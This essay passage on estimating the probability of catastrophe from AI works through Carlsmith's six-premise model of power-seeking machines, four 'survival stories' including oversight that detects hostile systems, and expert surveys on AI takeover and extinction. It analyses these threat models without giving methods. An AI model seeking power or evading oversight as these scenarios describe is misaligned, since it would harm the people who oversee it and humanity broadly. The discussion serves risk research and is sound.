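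Klotz thinks the most compelling objection is that intelligence can also prevent extinction. Humans have eradicated smallpox, and in 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. He replies that intelligence seems to create extinction risks faster than it learns to manage them. He may be right, because the natural risk of extinction is low. If a species like ours normally lasts a million years, removing every natural threat would reduce its risk of extinction by only about one in ten thousand per century. Nuclear war or an engineered plague would not have to be very likely to outweigh that.

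He concludes that the long-term value of general intelligence is an open question, and that people who want to build it into machines should therefore have to show that the risks are manageable. That may be a sensible rule for a technology that could be this dangerous, but the evolutionary record gives it little support, because too little evidence that general intelligence is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous.

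## How much the human case adds to the probability of catastrophe

Most people who worry about AI don't think a catastrophe is certain, and most sceptics don't think it is impossible. They disagree mainly about how likely it is. To get a probability from a chain of uncertain premises, you can multiply the probabilities of the premises, as long as each one takes the earlier premises as given:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

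Here $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of B if A is true. If a company has an 80% chance of building a dangerous machine, and the machine has a 50% chance of escaping if built, the chance of an escape is 40%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers only catastrophes before 2070, and only machines that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These machines also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from having power over people.

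| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such machines | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
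| This permanently disempowers more or less everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounds this to 5%, and would add a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he reported that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. His central estimate ranged from about 1% to 10%, depending partly on his mood, and trying low and high values for the premises gave him results from 1% to 40%.

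The two 40% figures lower the total the most. Carlsmith expects it would be very hard to build a machine that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever the situation, but he is much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaved well in the situations it actually met. The figure for disempowerment is also low because a trillion dollars of damage, though about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, is still far short of everyone in the world being permanently disempowered.

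### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, come at the question from the other side. They start from a simple argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and will destroy humanity if they do. They then describe four "survival stories", in each of which part of that argument is false:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so nobody can build extremely powerful AI.
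- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals stop it from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** some systems do have the goal of destroying us, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity survives if any one of these four stories comes true, so the probability of destruction is the probability that all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of coming true given that the earlier ones have failed, that probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. The table shows the chance that each of five imaginary people in the paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne gives to each story.

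| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Moderate differences about each story become enormous differences about the result. The pessimist's final figure is more than six thousand times the strong optimist's.

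Cappelen and colleagues think that the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. If you give the two plateaus together an 80% chance, keeping the risk down to 5% requires at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight would work. A low estimate therefore requires a good deal of confidence somewhere, but whether that confidence is misplaced depends on their arguments about each story.

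The two approaches use the same mathematics, but they may lead a cautious person to quite different answers. Someone who is reluctant to give any premise a probability above 50% will give Carlsmith's six premises a joint probability of at most 1.6%. If the same person is reluctant to give any survival story a probability above 50%, they will put the risk at 6.25% or more.

The results also cover different periods. Carlsmith stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, over which small risks add up. A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 5% over 49 years, but about 95% over 3,000. Cappelen and colleagues rely on this long period when they answer a critic who is more hopeful about alignment. A person could accept both papers' conclusions without thinking anyone alive today is in much danger.

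### Where the human evidence goes

In both calculations, human intelligence is mainly evidence that people can build the machines at all. It supports that part of Carlsmith's first premise and is evidence against a technical plateau. It has little bearing on whether governments will ban the research or overseers will catch a dangerous system.

What humans did to other species may bear on whether machines could disempower us. Carlsmith calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees never controlled what happened to mice, despite being much more intelligent. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build AI.

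An invented example shows how much the human case could add. Suppose you think there is a 0.5 probability that anyone can build a machine with general intelligence, and a 0.1 probability that all the remaining steps to catastrophe happen if they do. Your total is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. You then read about octopuses, crows and brain emulation, and raise the 0.5 to 0.95. The total nearly doubles, to 0.095. But even if you were certain that people can build the machine, the total would be only 0.1. To reach 0.3, you would need evidence that the remaining steps are more likely.

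The same limit applies to Carlsmith's estimate. If he had been certain of his first premise and left the other five alone, his product would have been about 7.9%, so he probably changed his mind about other premises too when he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Even 7.9% overstates what the human case can add, because his first premise has a deadline of 2070 and the existence of people is very weak evidence about when such machines could be built. Suppose, for illustration, that his 65% came from a 90% chance that people can ever build them and a 72% chance that they could do so by 2070 if they ever can. The human case could raise only the 90%, and raising it to 100% would increase the final result from 5.1% to 5.7%.

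The human case makes the most difference to people who feel safe because they think general AI is impossible. If the strong optimist in the table ruled out a technical plateau, their estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, but only to one in a thousand. The pessimist already thought a plateau unlikely, so the same change would raise their estimate from about 66% to 73%.

### Why a familiar fact may add nothing

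These examples assume that the human evidence is new to the person making the estimate. But everybody who estimates the risk already knows that people can do surgery and fly to the moon. The probability of a hypothesis $H$ given some evidence $E$ is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}$$

If you are already certain of $E$, then $P(E) = 1$ and $P(H \text{ and } E) = P(H)$, so your estimate doesn't change. Someone who says 5% after taking human versatility into account should not move to 6% when they read about it in a book, because that would count the same evidence twice.

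This mistake is easy to make because a vivid reminder feels like new information. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* discusses Carlsmith's similar observation that people who expect rapid AI progress often become more worried when an impressive new model appears, even though it is no better than they expected.

The human case can still sometimes change a person's estimate, because nobody sees everything that follows from what they know. A person might know all about human abilities and still assume, without much thought, that reasoning requires something no machine could have. Chalmers's argument about emulating brains could reasonably change their estimate even if it contained no facts new to them, but they can correct that mistake only once. Some details, such as a crow that bends wire into a hook, may also be new to them. Most people who have followed the debate for years have presumably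 corrected such mistakes and learned such details already, so the human case should hardly change their estimates.

### Objections to multiplying

Many people distrust calculations like Carlsmith's, whatever numbers go into them. One reason is that the premises are related. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced machines are hard to control. If they are, each of three premises is 80% likely to be true, and if they aren't, each is 20% likely. Each premise is then 50% likely on its own, and someone who multiplies the three probabilities together will get 12.5%. The right answer is 26%. If one premise is true, the machines are probably hard to control, which makes the other premises more likely, so the correct figures to multiply are 50%, 68% and 76%.

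Carlsmith's method uses the correct figures, because he estimates the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The objection is therefore about whether people can do this well, and he admits that it may be hard to imagine having learned that the earlier premises were true. However, the truth of an earlier premise can also make a later one less likely. If machines did a trillion dollars of damage, governments might take the danger seriously and ban them, which would make total disempowerment less likely than it had seemed.

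Another objection is that you can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Someone reluctant to go above 90% for any step will end up with a total of at most 53% after six steps and 12% after twenty. The number of steps is also arbitrary. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument as Carlsmith but includes a separate claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems.

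Carlsmith replies that using very few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events do depend on many conditions. He also tried a version with only three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, close to his original answer. This isn't much of an independent check, since he was deliberately keeping his figures consistent and was used to thinking in terms of six premises. Giving the two versions to different people who had seen neither would be more informative.

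Finally, there may be several routes to the same catastrophe. Carlsmith agrees that this makes his result a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking machines, and he leaves out misuse by people altogether. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a single multiplication would hide differences between the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. They split the probability into two parts, one for existential outcomes that follow a worldwide AI disaster and one for those that don't, including gradual disempowerment. If the first part were 5% and the second 3%, the total would be 8%. So refuting one of Carlsmith's premises rules out only the routes that depend on it.

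Leaving out survival stories, by contrast, raises the estimate of catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues mention that hostile machines might be stuck in a permanent stalemate with one another, or that people might merge with AI. Counting either as an extra way to survive would lower the estimate. Both calculations are probably more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling on a number.

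### What experts estimate

The most widely quoted estimates come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, led by Katja Grace. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 answers to one question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The share of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction varied with the wording of the question, from 37.8% to 51.4% according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

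A median of 5% happens to match Carlsmith's original estimate, but few of the researchers surveyed will have worked through six premises as he did. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he doesn't think most people who answer such surveys are "performing a careful risk analysis". Grace, who ran the survey again in 2024, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and says that people have underestimated how robust its methods are. But even an excellent survey can show only what researchers believe, and researchers who build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects on civilisation.

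The results also depend heavily on who answers. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. People who think the risk is negligible don't usually go to such meetings, and one commenter objected that most of the guests came from a single cluster of opinion among people who worry about AI. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%.

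An open-ended question gives a very different impression. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, which included a question about what worried them most. The title of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) sums up the result but overstates it. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction might still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

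The newest survey results are from November 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that policy view while thinking a catastrophe quite unlikely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the question from Grace's survey. Their answers probably reflect what people have written more than the risk itself, because the models learned from human writing and then from developers with their own views about what a model should say.

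Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from less than 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that people mean different things by "doom". Their estimates also cover different periods and assume different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives examples. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

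A person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe can depend heavily on what counts as catastrophe. A commenter on the February survey puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agrees with a colleague's guess that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. His estimate of "doom" is therefore about 35% if takeover counts and about 9% if only extinction does.

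### Where the concerned and the sceptical disagree

Structured debates can be more informative than a list of estimates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Another commenter on the February survey reports that, excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of the tournament estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

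In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published a smaller follow-up study in which 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical, tried to work out why they disagreed. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work, so they don't seem to have disagreed mainly about whether people could build general AI. They were also much closer about the next thousand years, putting the chance of very severe harm from AI at 30% and 40%, so part of their disagreement was about how quickly things could go wrong.

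Even differences over when general AI will arrive seem to explain little of the disagreement about risk, at least among people who are already worried. In the February 2026 survey, respondents who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

Beliefs about goals and control seem to matter more. Intelligibberish describes a survey by Field of 111 AI experts, who fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a "controllable tool" and one that saw it as an "uncontrollable agent". The second group took existential risk far more seriously. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and those who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may look for arguments, and we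 can't tell which from the survey. The disagreement over whether AI is a tool or an agent is about what goals machines will have and whether people can restrain them, which are roughly the subjects of Carlsmith's two 40% figures.

Human generality itself hardly comes up. LeCun denies that human intelligence is general and gives one of the lowest estimates of the risk, but his reasons for not worrying are mostly about the goals machines will have.
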